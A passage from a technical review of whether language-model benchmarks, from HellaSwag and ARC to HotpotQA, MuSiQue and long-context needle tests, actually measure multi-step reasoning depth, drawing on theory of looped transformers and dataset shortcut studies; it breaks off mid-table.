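More fundamentally, the number of steps a question requires depends on what the model already knows. One question asks how giant redwood trees change energy, and the answer is from solar into chemical energy. Boratko and colleagues point out that someone who finds the sentence "Trees change solar energy into chemical energy" only has to match it to the option. Someone who finds that plants do this must also find that trees are plants. The number of steps for a language model likewise depends on which of these facts its parameters contain, and nobody knows which they do. The four-link chain of variables avoids this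 problem because the prompt contains every fact.

Much of the original difficulty of ARC-Challenge was in finding the right facts. Boratko and colleagues tested an early question-answering model on 47 questions. It answered 7 correctly when given sentences from a standard search and 27 when given sentences that people had selected, with no change in its ability to reason.

*Write Back the Δ* (2026), which also tests changes to transformers, classifies its tests more carefully. Its multi-hop tests are HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions draw on several passages. It groups ARC-Challenge with shorter-context tests of knowledge, science and reasoning.

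### Scores close to guessing

Many architecture papers test models that are too small to do well on these tests. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies looped mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many small sub-networks. Its smallest ordinary model, with about 100 million parameters, scored 26.85% on HellaSwag and 48.46% on WinoGrande.

One of their failed runs shows how little such scores can mean. They looped the same model six times without any measures to keep it stable, and training collapsed. Its perplexity was 1,311, compared with 26 for the working model, so it could barely predict text at all. Here are both models' scores in percent, including Social IQa, a test with three options per question about social situations:

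| Test | Guessing | Working model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 40.07 | 27.53 |
| PIQA | 50 | 57.02 | 48.91 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 26.85 | 25.51 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.20 | 27.40 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 34.54 | 34.90 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.95 | 24.49 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.46 | 51.54 |
| Average | 33.3 | 36.73 | 34.33 |

The collapsed model scored higher on four of the seven tests. The working model has the higher average only because of ARC-Easy and PIQA, and on PIQA a model can get much of its score from the answer options alone. Someone who saw only the averages might mistake the 2.4-point gap for a modest difference in commonsense reasoning between two functioning models.

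The HellaSwag score is 1.85 points above guessing, which is over four standard errors with more than 10,000 questions, so it isn't pure luck. But with such a small margin, it is very hard to tell a slightly better design from a slightly worse one on HellaSwag, and at this size you can't do so at all on WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge.

Some of the tests remain uninformative for larger models. He and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. It reached 66.0% on PIQA and 37.1% on HellaSwag, but only 50.3% on WinoGrande and 26.7% on ARC-Challenge, both close to chance. *Write Back the Δ* reports an ARC-Challenge score of 35.7% for Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model that Google trained on far more text, so size isn't the only factor. Gemma 3 4B scores 56.2%. Before using one of these tests to compare designs, researchers need to check that their baseline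 scores clearly above chance on it.

### Why researchers keep using them

These tests take little compute. In a full run of HellaSwag, the model processes about 40,000 short texts and generates nothing, so there are no written answers to grade. Log-likelihood scoring works on a model trained only to predict text, so researchers can run the tests at many points during training. Harder reasoning tests often need a model that can follow instructions and write long answers, which a 350-million-parameter model halfway through training usually can't do.

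These tests also make it easier to compare papers. Chizhov and colleagues list reports on GPT-4, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 that include HellaSwag. But the comparison holds only if the papers use the same scoring method, as the gap between Qwen's 84% and 92% illustrates.

Scores above chance can also track progress. When He and colleagues improved their 1.7-billion-parameter model with stabilized looping, perplexity fell from 9.62 to 7.77, HellaSwag rose from 37.1% to 48.8%, and ARC-Easy rose from 50.2% to 57.7%. Even Chizhov and colleagues, who consider HellaSwag a weak measure of commonsense reasoning, accept that it may be a useful engineering signal when combined with other tests.

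One way to combine tests is the Core score, which Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, use to compare looped models. It covers 21 families of tasks and uses centered accuracy, which puts guessing at zero and a perfect score at one:

centered accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, the smallest model's 26.85% on HellaSwag becomes 0.025 and its 57.02% on PIQA becomes 0.14. Centering keeps readers from mistaking 50% on a two-option test for partial success. It doesn't reduce the noise in each test, and it can't show whether correct answers came from reasoning, knowledge or odd wording in the wrong options.

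HellaSwag scores improve along with perplexity, as expected, because HellaSwag is a form of text prediction under log-likelihood scoring. The model has to give one real continuation a higher probability than three artificial ones. A design that predicts text better will usually score higher, whether or not the model can follow a longer chain of steps.

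## Which tasks force a model to work in sequence?

Researchers usually test reasoning depth with generated puzzles, because they can set the number of steps in each one. But a network may need fewer steps than the puzzle has, just as combining neighboring links solved the four-link chain in two rounds. A transformer can sometimes reach the end of a 16-link chain in four or five rounds, and sometimes in one, because its attention works on every token at once.

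### Sixteen hops in four rounds

The p-hop task tests chain-following with no background knowledge. The input is a string of letters. To make one hop, start at a letter, find the most recent earlier copy of it, and move to the letter just after that copy. The question is which letter you reach after p hops from the end of the string. Here is an example with four hops:

`d e c d b c a b a`

In the string "d e c d b c a b a", the last letter is an a, at position 9. Its earlier copy is at position 7, so the first hop lands on the next letter, the b at position 8. The earlier b is at position 5, so the second hop lands on the c at position 6. The third hop lands on the d at position 4 and the fourth on the e at position 2, so the answer is e.

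A network can work out the first hop from every position at the same time. Each position then looks up where its target points and takes that as its new target, which is two hops away. Repeating this gives targets four hops away. This method is known as pointer doubling:

| Starting position | One hop | After one doubling | After two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | none |
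| 6 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 2 | none | none |

Every round doubles the distance, so once each position has its first target, 16 hops take four rounds and 1,024 hops take ten.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can solve a k-hop task with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Two layers are enough for one hop, and each doubling of the number of hops adds one layer, so six are enough for 16 hops. When they trained transformers on the task, the number of layers the models needed matched the theory, and the models' internal workings were similar to those the theory describes.

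The proof limits how much information can move between tokens but allows any calculation at each token's position, so a real transformer might need more layers. The claim that far fewer layers would not be enough rests on the unproved conjecture that networks of computers with small memories need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points each.

Doubling the puzzle's depth from 16 hops to 32 therefore takes only one more layer. Sanford and colleagues also proved that recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, can't solve the task at a reasonable size. If a transformer beats a recurrent network on p-hop, that may be because the transformer is better at working in parallel.

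### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Pointer doubling needs a few more layers as the chain grows, but some tasks need no extra layers. Theorists describe the limits of a fixed number of layers using TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. The gates include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

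*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems outside TC0. Those proofs assume that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, as they do in real models.

Some tasks that look sequential are in TC0, because majority gates make counting easy. One example is the liar chain from the first section, in which each person calls the previous one honest or a liar. Someone who follows the chain keeps the verdict at every "honest" and flips it at every "liar". But two flips cancel, so if the first person is honest, the last one is honest exactly when the number of "liar" statements is even. A model can count those statements all at once, without following the chain.

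Swaps are different because their order matters. Suppose Ana has a cup, Ben has a hat and Cy has a pen. If Ana and Ben swap and then Ben and Cy swap, the cup ends up with Cy. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, the cup ends up with Ben.

With five or more objects, tracking swaps becomes hard enough that most theorists believe it lies outside TC0. The reason is a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s, which turns logic into rearrangements of five objects. Take two rearrangements, A and B, and two conditions, x and y, and do the following:

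1. Apply A if x is true.
2. Apply B if y is true.
3. Undo A if x is true.
4. Undo B if y is true.

Suppose a list of steps applies rearrangement A if x is true, then B if y is true, then reverses A if x is true, then reverses B if y is true. If x is false, only B and its reversal are applied, and they cancel. If y is false, A and its reversal cancel. If both are true, then for suitable choices of A and B the objects end up in a new order, so the final order shows whether x and y are both true. Nesting this procedure turns any logical formula into a list of rearrangements of manageable length. A network that could track five objects through a list of any length with a fixed number of layers could then evaluate any formula. Most theorists think TC0 circuits can't evaluate every formula, but nobody has proved it. With four objects or fewer, everything cancels after a few levels of nesting, and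 a fixed number of layers is enough.

This limit disappears if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. A list of five entries can record a swap among five people by stating where each person's object goes. Two neighboring lists combine into one list that still has five entries, so a network can merge 16 swaps into eight lists, then four, two and one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a looped transformer can do this for every regular language, meaning any task that requires only reading symbols in order and remembering which of a fixed number of states applies. Their proof assumes a simplified form of attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens, but in their experiments the depth that models needed in training closely matched the theory.

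They also calculated that a transformer with 32 layers can in principle recognize any regular language for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so for inputs of up to 440,000. Doubling the input length requires about four more layers. If a 32-layer model loses track of an object after five swaps, the TC0 limit isn't the reason, because some setting of its weights would produce the right answer.

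In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026) tested how many layers small models need to compute the running product of a sequence. They used three mathematical systems with 60 elements each, including addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter, and the even rearrangements of five objects, where it does. As the sequences grew from 5 to 40 elements, transformers generally needed more layers to reach 70% accuracy. An LSTM needed only one layer, because it updates its state sequentially, once per element.

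Written steps also get around the limit of a fixed number of layers, but the number of steps has to grow faster with input length than the number of layers would. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps proportional to log n aren't enough for these tasks, assuming the standard conjectures about TC0. In earlier work, they showed that about one written step per input symbol is enough to recognize any regular language. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

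Saunshi and colleagues showed that, in theory, a looped transformer can reproduce m written steps in m loops. But as Le and colleagues point out, the construction also uses m extra token positions, a wider internal state and more attention heads, so it doesn't prove that looping alone is enough. They suggest varying the number of loops and the number of extra positions separately on tasks of known depth.

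All these proofs are about what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, describes linking these results to trained models as a central challenge.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the parameters

In p-hop, the prompt contains every link, and each position can hold its own pointer. The task is different when the model has to recall the links from training.

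Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, invented up to 500 people and gave each one up to 20 relations, such as a teacher and an instructor. They trained small GPT-2 models, with 12 layers, on all of these facts and on some questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer new questions immediately, without writing any steps. With enough training questions, they got close to 100% on two, three and four hops. The number of questions they needed grew steeply:

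| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

"Needed" here means the smallest number of training questions tried that gave at least 80% accuracy. The share of questions the models had to see fell with each hop, so they weren't just memorizing answers. But the absolute number rose tenfold each time because of the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough again. Teaching two-hop questions first, then three-hop and four-hop ones, reduced the four-hop requirement from 2 million to 100,000.

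Questions with more hops also required more layers. On a smaller version of the task, models needed three layers to pass 90% on two-hop questions, four on three-hop questions and five on four-hop questions. In the 12-layer model, the first layer handled the first hop, and later hops happened in successively deeper layers.

Pointer doubling is much harder here. To merge "teacher of" and "instructor of" before reading Jennifer's name, the model would need a table that lists the teacher of each person's instructor. Such a table has five entries for swaps among five people, but it can have hundreds here, and each pair of relations needs its own table.

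Yao and colleagues turned a version of this argument into a proof. The relations come before the name in the question, so the model can only prepare a summary of the combined relation and pass it on to the last few tokens. The number of possible combined relations can grow exponentially with the number of hops, so the summary needs more and more bits. They derive this lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

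L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per internal number, d is the model's width and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about, and it applies to a worst-case set of relations.

For the models tested, the formula hardly constrains the number of layers. With a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.18 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The evidence for linear growth comes instead from the experiment with three, four and five layers, which is suggestive but covers a narrow range.

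A model can also fail to recall learned facts in sequence even when it has enough layers for every step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) taught models 40,000 facts but kept 5% of them out of all two-hop training questions. When tested on two-hop questions that used only those held-out facts, an ordinary eight-layer transformer failed completely, although eight layers are plenty for two hops. It often found the intermediate person but couldn't look up the second fact, because it had stored that fact only in its early layers. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to answer such questions, because the second pass could use the same stored facts as the first.

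### Puzzles with a set number of steps

Tian Ye and colleagues introduced iGSM in 2024 to generate school-style math problems from a graph of quantities that depend on each other. For example, each bag might hold 4 pens, each locker 2 more bags than a bag holds pens, and each hall 3 times as many lockers as a locker holds bags. Finding the number of lockers in a hall takes an addition and then a multiplication. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so a model can't fail just because it is bad at long multiplication. The problems also include quantities that aren't needed for the answer.

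iGSM sets the number of operations, which can be much larger than the depth because a model can add a long list of numbers in pairs. Even a real chain can collapse, because "3 times as many, plus 2" followed by "5 times as many, plus 1" is the same as "15 times as many, plus 11". A network could merge such steps in pairs, as it can with swaps. Saunshi and colleagues used both iGSM and p-hop to compare looped and ordinary transformers.

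Gan and colleagues tested SanSi, their looped model, on liar chains and object swaps. A model can solve a plain liar chain by counting how often "lies" appears, so they added a second, irrelevant chain of the same length to each puzzle and shuffled the sentences of both chains together. The total count then includes both chains and gives no information about the answer. In their checks, simple rules and a classifier that saw only which words appeared did no better than chance.

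Those checks rule out counting but not pointer doubling. Each speaker's statement acts as a pointer to the person they are talking about, with an instruction to keep or flip the verdict. Each round merges neighboring pointers in pairs, halving the chain, so 16 links take only four rounds.

The object-swap puzzles involve five people, and each has k swaps that move the object in question and k that don't. Gan and colleagues trained models on both tasks at depths of 1 to 8 and tested them at depths of up to 16, with 120 items per depth. They say a model "holds" a depth if it answers at least 75% of items correctly at that depth and at every smaller one.

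This criterion is stricter for swaps. Guessing gives 50% on liar chains, so 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. On swaps, guessing gives 20%, and halfway is 60%. The last column below applies that threshold to their published accuracies:

| Model | Liar chains, 75% | Swaps, 75% | Swaps, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SanSi, one loop | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| SanSi, two loops | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| SanSi, four loops | 11 | 7 | 11 |
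| SanSi, eight loops | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, single pass | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With the adjusted threshold, one, two and four loops reach the same depths on both tasks. This is a little surprising because swaps are harder in theory, but the theory concerns inputs of unlimited length and these puzzles are short.

Qwen3.5-4B has three times as many parameters as SanSi, but on liar chains it holds only the same depth as SanSi with a single loop. Small changes in score could shift the exact depths, since Qwen missed depth 4 by 0.3 percentage points and SanSi with eight loops missed depth 12 by 1.1. Training also matters, and Qwen held depth 5 when Gan and colleagues trained it four times as long. The gap on longer chains doesn't depend on any threshold. Even after the extra training, Qwen got 51.5% on chains of 9 to 16 steps, against SanSi's 72.6%. Deeper puzzles are also longer, but none has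 more than 336 tokens, so length is unlikely to explain much of these results.

Each of SanSi's loops runs through 24 layers, far more than pointer doubling should need to follow 16 links, yet the model could follow only three links with one loop. Each additional loop added about three more, much slower growth than doubling would have produced. The model apparently learned a slower method than its architecture allows.

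Cellular automata are better at blocking shortcuts. An automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbors. Rodkin and colleagues showed small models ten successive states of a 20-cell row and asked for the state one to four steps later. Each cell's next state depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules, and no test rule had appeared in training. The models therefore had to work out the rule from the examples and apply it repeatedly.

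A four-layer transformer predicted the whole row correctly 95% of the time for one step, 40% for two, and less than 25% for three or four. Making the model wider hardly helped, but adding layers did. Accuracy on two steps leveled off at four to six layers and accuracy on three steps at about 12, but even 16 layers weren't enough for four steps. The LSTM also failed at two steps, although it had done well on sequences of rearrangements. An LSTM computes sequentially as it reads, but this task requires extra steps after the input ends.

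Merging steps is harder with a cellular automaton than with swaps. The combined effect of any number of swaps among five people fits in a list of five entries. But two applications of a five-cell rule combine into a rule over nine cells, with 512 entries, and four combine into a rule over 17 cells, with 131,072. For long runs, there may be no good way to work in parallel. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting one simple automaton, Rule 110, is P-complete, which most theorists take to mean that parallel work can't speed it up much.

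Still, some items are easy. In one example from Rodkin and colleagues, the row alternates between two patterns from the fourth state on, so a model could predict any number of steps ahead by copying a row from the prompt. Test designers could avoid this by discarding sequences that repeat.

Writing out intermediate work made the biggest difference. A four-layer transformer trained to write out every intermediate state scored over 90% on problems of up to four steps. Another, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards only for the final answer, managed three steps by writing its own intermediate tokens. Letting a model set how many times it repeated its layers added about one step.

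Rodkin and colleagues also turned the puzzle into a story about friends at a table who raise their hands according to a hidden rule. In the easiest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got about 72% right when predicting one round ahead and 69% when predicting four. Because accuracy fell so little over the extra rounds, most of its mistakes probably came from working out the rule or from the scoring, since the program that extracted the answers was only about 80% accurate. In a harder version with 20 friends, none of the models they tried reached 10%.

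### Chains longer than any in training

A model that solves problems at every depth it was trained on may have learned a separate method for each depth. If it has instead learned a step it can repeat, it should also solve problems that need longer chains.

Kohli and colleagues tested this with 200 entities and ten relations, again using facts the model had to learn in training. They started with two-hop questions and added a hop each time the model reached 95% accuracy. A four-layer block, run a varying number of times up to eight, took more than 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, but then needed few additional steps to reach 19 hops. This suggests that the hard part was learning a single reusable hop.

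A model that always used eight loops in training learned up to 16 hops, or one hop for every two layer applications. It struggled with longer chains when tested with eight loops, but followed chains of up to 24 hops when given more. To check that this wasn't just an effect of training on longer chains, Kohli and colleagues also trained several models on chains of at most 12 hops. The eight-loop model then reached 19 hops, and the six-loop model reached 14. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers never got past the depths they had trained on.

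In an earlier version of the experiment, the models seemed far more successful but were ignoring most of the chain. Those trained on up to 40 hops did well even at 80. When Kohli and colleagues took a 60-hop question and replaced parts of the model's internal state with parts from an unrelated question, only the last few relations affected the answer.

A model could guess the answer from the last few relations because the puzzle's chains tended to merge. Suppose each person's teacher is chosen at random from 200 people. Some people will teach several others, so only about 126 will be anyone's teacher. Each further relation merges more of the chains, and after enough hops they tend to end at the same few people wherever they started. Kohli and colleagues fixed this by making every relation one-to-one, so that no two people share a teacher. The model then can't learn anything about the answer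 from the last few relations unless it also knows where the earlier ones led.

Extra loops help only up to a point. In Kohli and colleagues' models, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew with each loop up to a peak, then shrank. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026), a model trained with three loops on paths through four points solved paths through 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more. Four times as many points took twice as many loops, which is the pattern pointer doubling would produce. SanSi, trained with eight loops, did no better on its depth tasks with 16.

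### Do the puzzles say anything about ordinary language?

Most of these models learned little besides one kind of puzzle. In Kohli and colleagues' experiments, every person and relation had its own token, so the models never had to handle varied wording, vague questions or irrelevant text. Kohli's and Rodkin's teams both caution that their results may not apply to large language models.

The argument for generated puzzles is that researchers know the steps in each one, whereas they can only roughly estimate the depth of a question about a real document. Generated puzzles can still have shortcuts, as the 80-hop result shows, but researchers can find and remove them.

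Some findings hold in more realistic models. Yao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text. It still needed about ten times as many training questions for three hops as for two, and about a hundred times as many for four. Gan and colleagues tested their liar chains on Jev, a commercial model that answers in a single pass and had no training on the puzzle. It solved every one-step chain, 86% of two-step chains and 63% of three-step chains, but its accuracy was close to chance from six steps on.

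The size of a model's advantage on puzzles carries over less well to other tasks. Gan and colleagues also trained SanSi and Qwen3.5-4B on a broad mix of existing datasets. The two scored about the same on the items that required multi-step reasoning, although SanSi led by more than 20 points on liar chains. The multi-step items may need fewer steps than liar chains, or Qwen may make up for its lack of loops with better knowledge of language. The puzzles are good evidence that looping helps a model learn long chains, but they don't measure how often ordinary questions contain such chains.

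## Do multi-hop document questions need several hops?

Many multi-hop document questions don't need several hops, because a model can often get the answer from one document and ignore the rest. Researchers often use questions that draw on two or more real documents to test multi-step reasoning. These questions are closer to ordinary use than generated puzzles, but question writers have less control over the steps.

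*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" This question takes two hops. A reader can look up Radiohead to find the name Thom Yorke, then use that name to look up his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, the person or thing that links the two documents without being named in the question.

### Hops and depth in the main datasets

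Most of this testing uses three sets of questions. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues followed hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles, showed crowd workers pairs of opening paragraphs, and had them write about 113,000 questions that needed both. In the usual version, the model gets the two needed paragraphs and eight distractors, paragraphs that a search program picked because their wording resembles the question.

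*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset generated from templates and Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Some of its questions use logical rules, such as "a mother's father is a maternal grandfather", so a question about someone's maternal grandfather names one relation but needs two lookups.

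*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins single-hop questions from older datasets into about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. One asks what currency is used where Billy Giles died. Its three hops go from Giles to Belfast, from Belfast to Northern Ireland, and from Northern Ireland to the pound sterling.

The number of hops in a question from these datasets does not always equal its depth. One three-hop MuSiQue question asks when the company that "McDonaldization" is named after first opened in the country where Horndean is. The model can identify McDonald's and England in either order, so the depth is two. Some 2WikiMultiHopQA questions ask which of two films has the older director. They need four documents, but the depth is three because the model can look up both directors at once, then both birth dates, and then compare them. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions,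 Yang and colleagues found that 42 required identifying a bridge entity before taking the second step. Others were comparisons or asked for the one thing that has two properties, which adds breadth more than depth.

### Answering from one paragraph

The best-known evidence of shortcuts comes from 2019 and 2020. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read the ten paragraphs supplied with each HotpotQA question separately and took its answer from the most promising one. The model couldn't combine paragraphs, yet it scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, compared with about 70 for the best model on the public leaderboard.

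People could do this too. On 200 bridge questions, they scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two needed ones. A closer look at 100 bridge questions explains why:

| What the question needed | Share |
|---|---|
| Both hops | 27% |
| One hop, because the distractors were too weak | 35% |
| One hop, because part of the question was redundant | 26% |
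| One hop, because it was never a multi-hop question | 8% |
| Unclear, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

One question asks which government position an actress held, and identifies her by a film role. Its distractors are weak because only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a model can answer without using the film. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that fooled their model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but retraining on similar distractors brought it back to 60. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) also adds misleading documents to HotpotQA to block this kind of shortcut.

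Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model to score each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for random choice. This probably slightly overstates how many questions can be answered without combining sentences, since finding the right sentence is easier than finding the answer within it. They also made a ten-option version of HotpotQA. A model that saw no documents got 68% right, and one that read them got 70%, so multiple choice had much the same weakness here as in HellaSwag.

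These experiments prove that shortcuts exist, but a more capable model might not use them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a check that works on any model. For a question that needs two facts, the model is run twice, with a different fact left out each time, and the answer with the higher confidence score is kept. If that answer is right, the model didn't need to connect the facts. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, and only 17.5 points of that depended on connecting facts.

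### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to make such shortcuts fail. For example, the second step in answering "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?" is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" They blanked out Nujoma's name and gave this second question to trained models along with ten paragraphs. If the models could still find the successor, the second step didn't depend on the first, and the researchers rejected it. Only 26.5% of second-step questions passed this filter.

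They also dropped first steps that models could answer without a document, and took the distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection. Finally, they kept the training and test questions from sharing any single-hop question, answer or paragraph, which had the largest effect. With an ordinary random split, a model limited to one paragraph scored 85 F1, compared with 32 on the finished dataset. Without the name-blanking filter, it scored 59.

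The table shows answer F1 for people and for models that can't do the intended reasoning:

| Who answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model with one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model with the question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model with the documents only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

In the table, a model that never saw the question scored 50 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so many of the answers must be identifiable from the documents alone. That makes it hard to accept Ho and colleagues' conclusion that the dataset ensures multi-hop reasoning, which they based partly on a single-hop model scoring 8.7 points lower on it than on HotpotQA.

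Comparing a model's scores at different hop counts can also help show whether it is using a shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues reason that if a model gets each hop right with probability p, it should get about p^k of k-hop questions right. A shortcut that uses only the last hop works equally well however long the chain is. One of their models, which read everything at once, scored about 42 F1 on two-, three- and four-hop questions. Another, which broke each question into steps and answered them in order, scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1. The first model's flat scores fit a shortcut better than step-by-step reasoning, although two-hop and four-hop questions may also differ in other ways.

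### What newer models get

All of those models are now very old. Newer ones have presumably learned many of the facts in these datasets, because the facts come from Wikipedia, and may be able to answer some questions without the documents. They may still chain several facts together, but they would be recalling those facts from their parameters instead of finding them in the documents.

Recent models are good at working out which steps a question needs. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave models MuSiQue questions with their paragraphs and had them write out the sub-questions and how these depend on each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, recovered 97% of the steps in two-hop questions and 92% in four-hop ones. The older Llama 3.1 70B recovered 92% and 59%.

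Answering the steps was harder. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct sub-questions, Claude's answers scored about 70 F1, Llama's 62 and GPT-5's only 47. Some of the difference probably comes from wording, because F1 penalizes a correct answer that uses more words than the official one.

Final accuracy still falls as hops are added, at least for weaker models. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, searched for its own passages and correctly answered 57.7% of two-hop, 44.0% of three-hop and 31.9% of four-hop MuSiQue questions. If it got each hop right 76% of the time, the formula p^k would predict 58%, 44% and 33%. But a missed hop can result from failed search rather than failed reasoning. Changing only the program that matches passages to queries lowered overall accuracy from 49.1% to 42.5%.

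Reasoning is sometimes a bigger problem than search. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) tested inexpensive open models on similar questions and found that the answer was already in the retrieved text in 73% to 84% of errors. Some of these may still be search failures, because the retrieved text can contain the answer but lack the passage needed to identify it.

Researchers still use all three datasets to compare leading models. *Toryx Stratum* (2026) describes runs from October 2026 that include GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both ran with reasoning on, because the services used couldn't switch it off, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ran with a reasoning budget of zero. Such a comparison can't show how many hops each model can do without writing anything down.

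Shortcuts also matter when researchers compare architectures. *Write Back the Δ* tests a way of feeding the results of later layers back into earlier ones. Accuracy rose by 4.1 to 5.1 points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, more than on any of the other six tests, and the paper links this to combining evidence across passages. The method may well help with that, but a model that reads single paragraphs better would also improve on these datasets, and the paper's main results don't include a check with documents removed.

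### Adding steps to a long input

The other common approach starts from a very long text. Gregory Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test from 2023 hides one sentence, the needle, in unrelated text and asks about it. The unrelated text makes the input longer without adding reasoning steps. The test also soon stopped separating the best models. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99% of needles in texts of up to a million tokens.

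Later designs make the task harder in different ways:

- RULER (2024) hides several needles, which adds breadth. It also has a variable-tracking task, in which assignments like those in the four-link chain are scattered through filler and the model has to list every variable that ends up with a given value.
- NoLiMa (2025) removes the words that the question and the needle share. The text might mention that Marta lives beside the Uffizi Gallery, and the question might be which character has been to Florence. The model can't match words, so it has to know where the Uffizi is.
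- BABILong (2024) scatters the sentences of a very short story through the text of real books. To say where the apple is, the model has to find out who picked it up and where that person went next.
- Michelangelo (2024) hides a structure that the model has to assemble. In one task, the text is a long series of operations on a Python list, many of them irrelevant, and the model has to report something about the final list.

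GraphNIAH (2026) goes further by hiding a network that the model has to search. These are the main settings of each design:

| Design | Depth | Breadth | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | One lookup | One fact | Any |
| RULER, several needles | One lookup each | Several facts | 4,000 to 128,000 |
| RULER, variable tracking | Set by the number of links | Set by the number of chains | 4,000 to 128,000 |
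| NoLiMa | One lookup plus one or two recalled facts | One needle | Mostly up to 32,000 |
| BABILong | Usually one to three facts in sequence | Few facts, more in counting tasks | Up to millions |
| Michelangelo, list task | Up to the number of relevant operations | One list | Up to about 1 million |
| GraphNIAH | 3 to 31 links | 100 to 250 papers per group | 200,000 to 922,000 |

The depths are for the intended solution, and some tasks also have shallower solutions. In the list task, for example, an instruction to empty the list would make everything before it irrelevant.

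Testers have also started to replace older long-context tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the firm's own long-context reasoning test, AA-LCR, among its legacy evaluations, though this doesn't prove that models have reached the test's ceiling. The firm's main index now includes a test with questions about long PDFs, and six of the index's nine tests let models use tools.

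### Searching a network of papers

In most of these tests, each fact points clearly to the next one. Tran and Saparov (2026) designed *GraphNIAH* so that the model has to choose between paths and sometimes establish that none exists. They put the titles and reference lists of real scientific papers into a long prompt with unrelated text, using papers published since April 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The model has to work out whether one paper connects to another through a chain of citations in either direction.

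The papers form groups, with no citations between groups. Tran and Saparov set depth by the number of papers on the path, breadth by the size of the groups, and length by the amount of filler. They count the papers at both ends of the path, so a depth of 32 means 31 links. They tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families on three kinds of question: whether a paper is reachable, which of four papers is reachable, and how many papers are reachable.

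Accuracy fell with depth for every model. Here are the percentages for the three with full figures, averaged over all kinds of question:

| Model | Shallowest setting | Deepest setting (32) |
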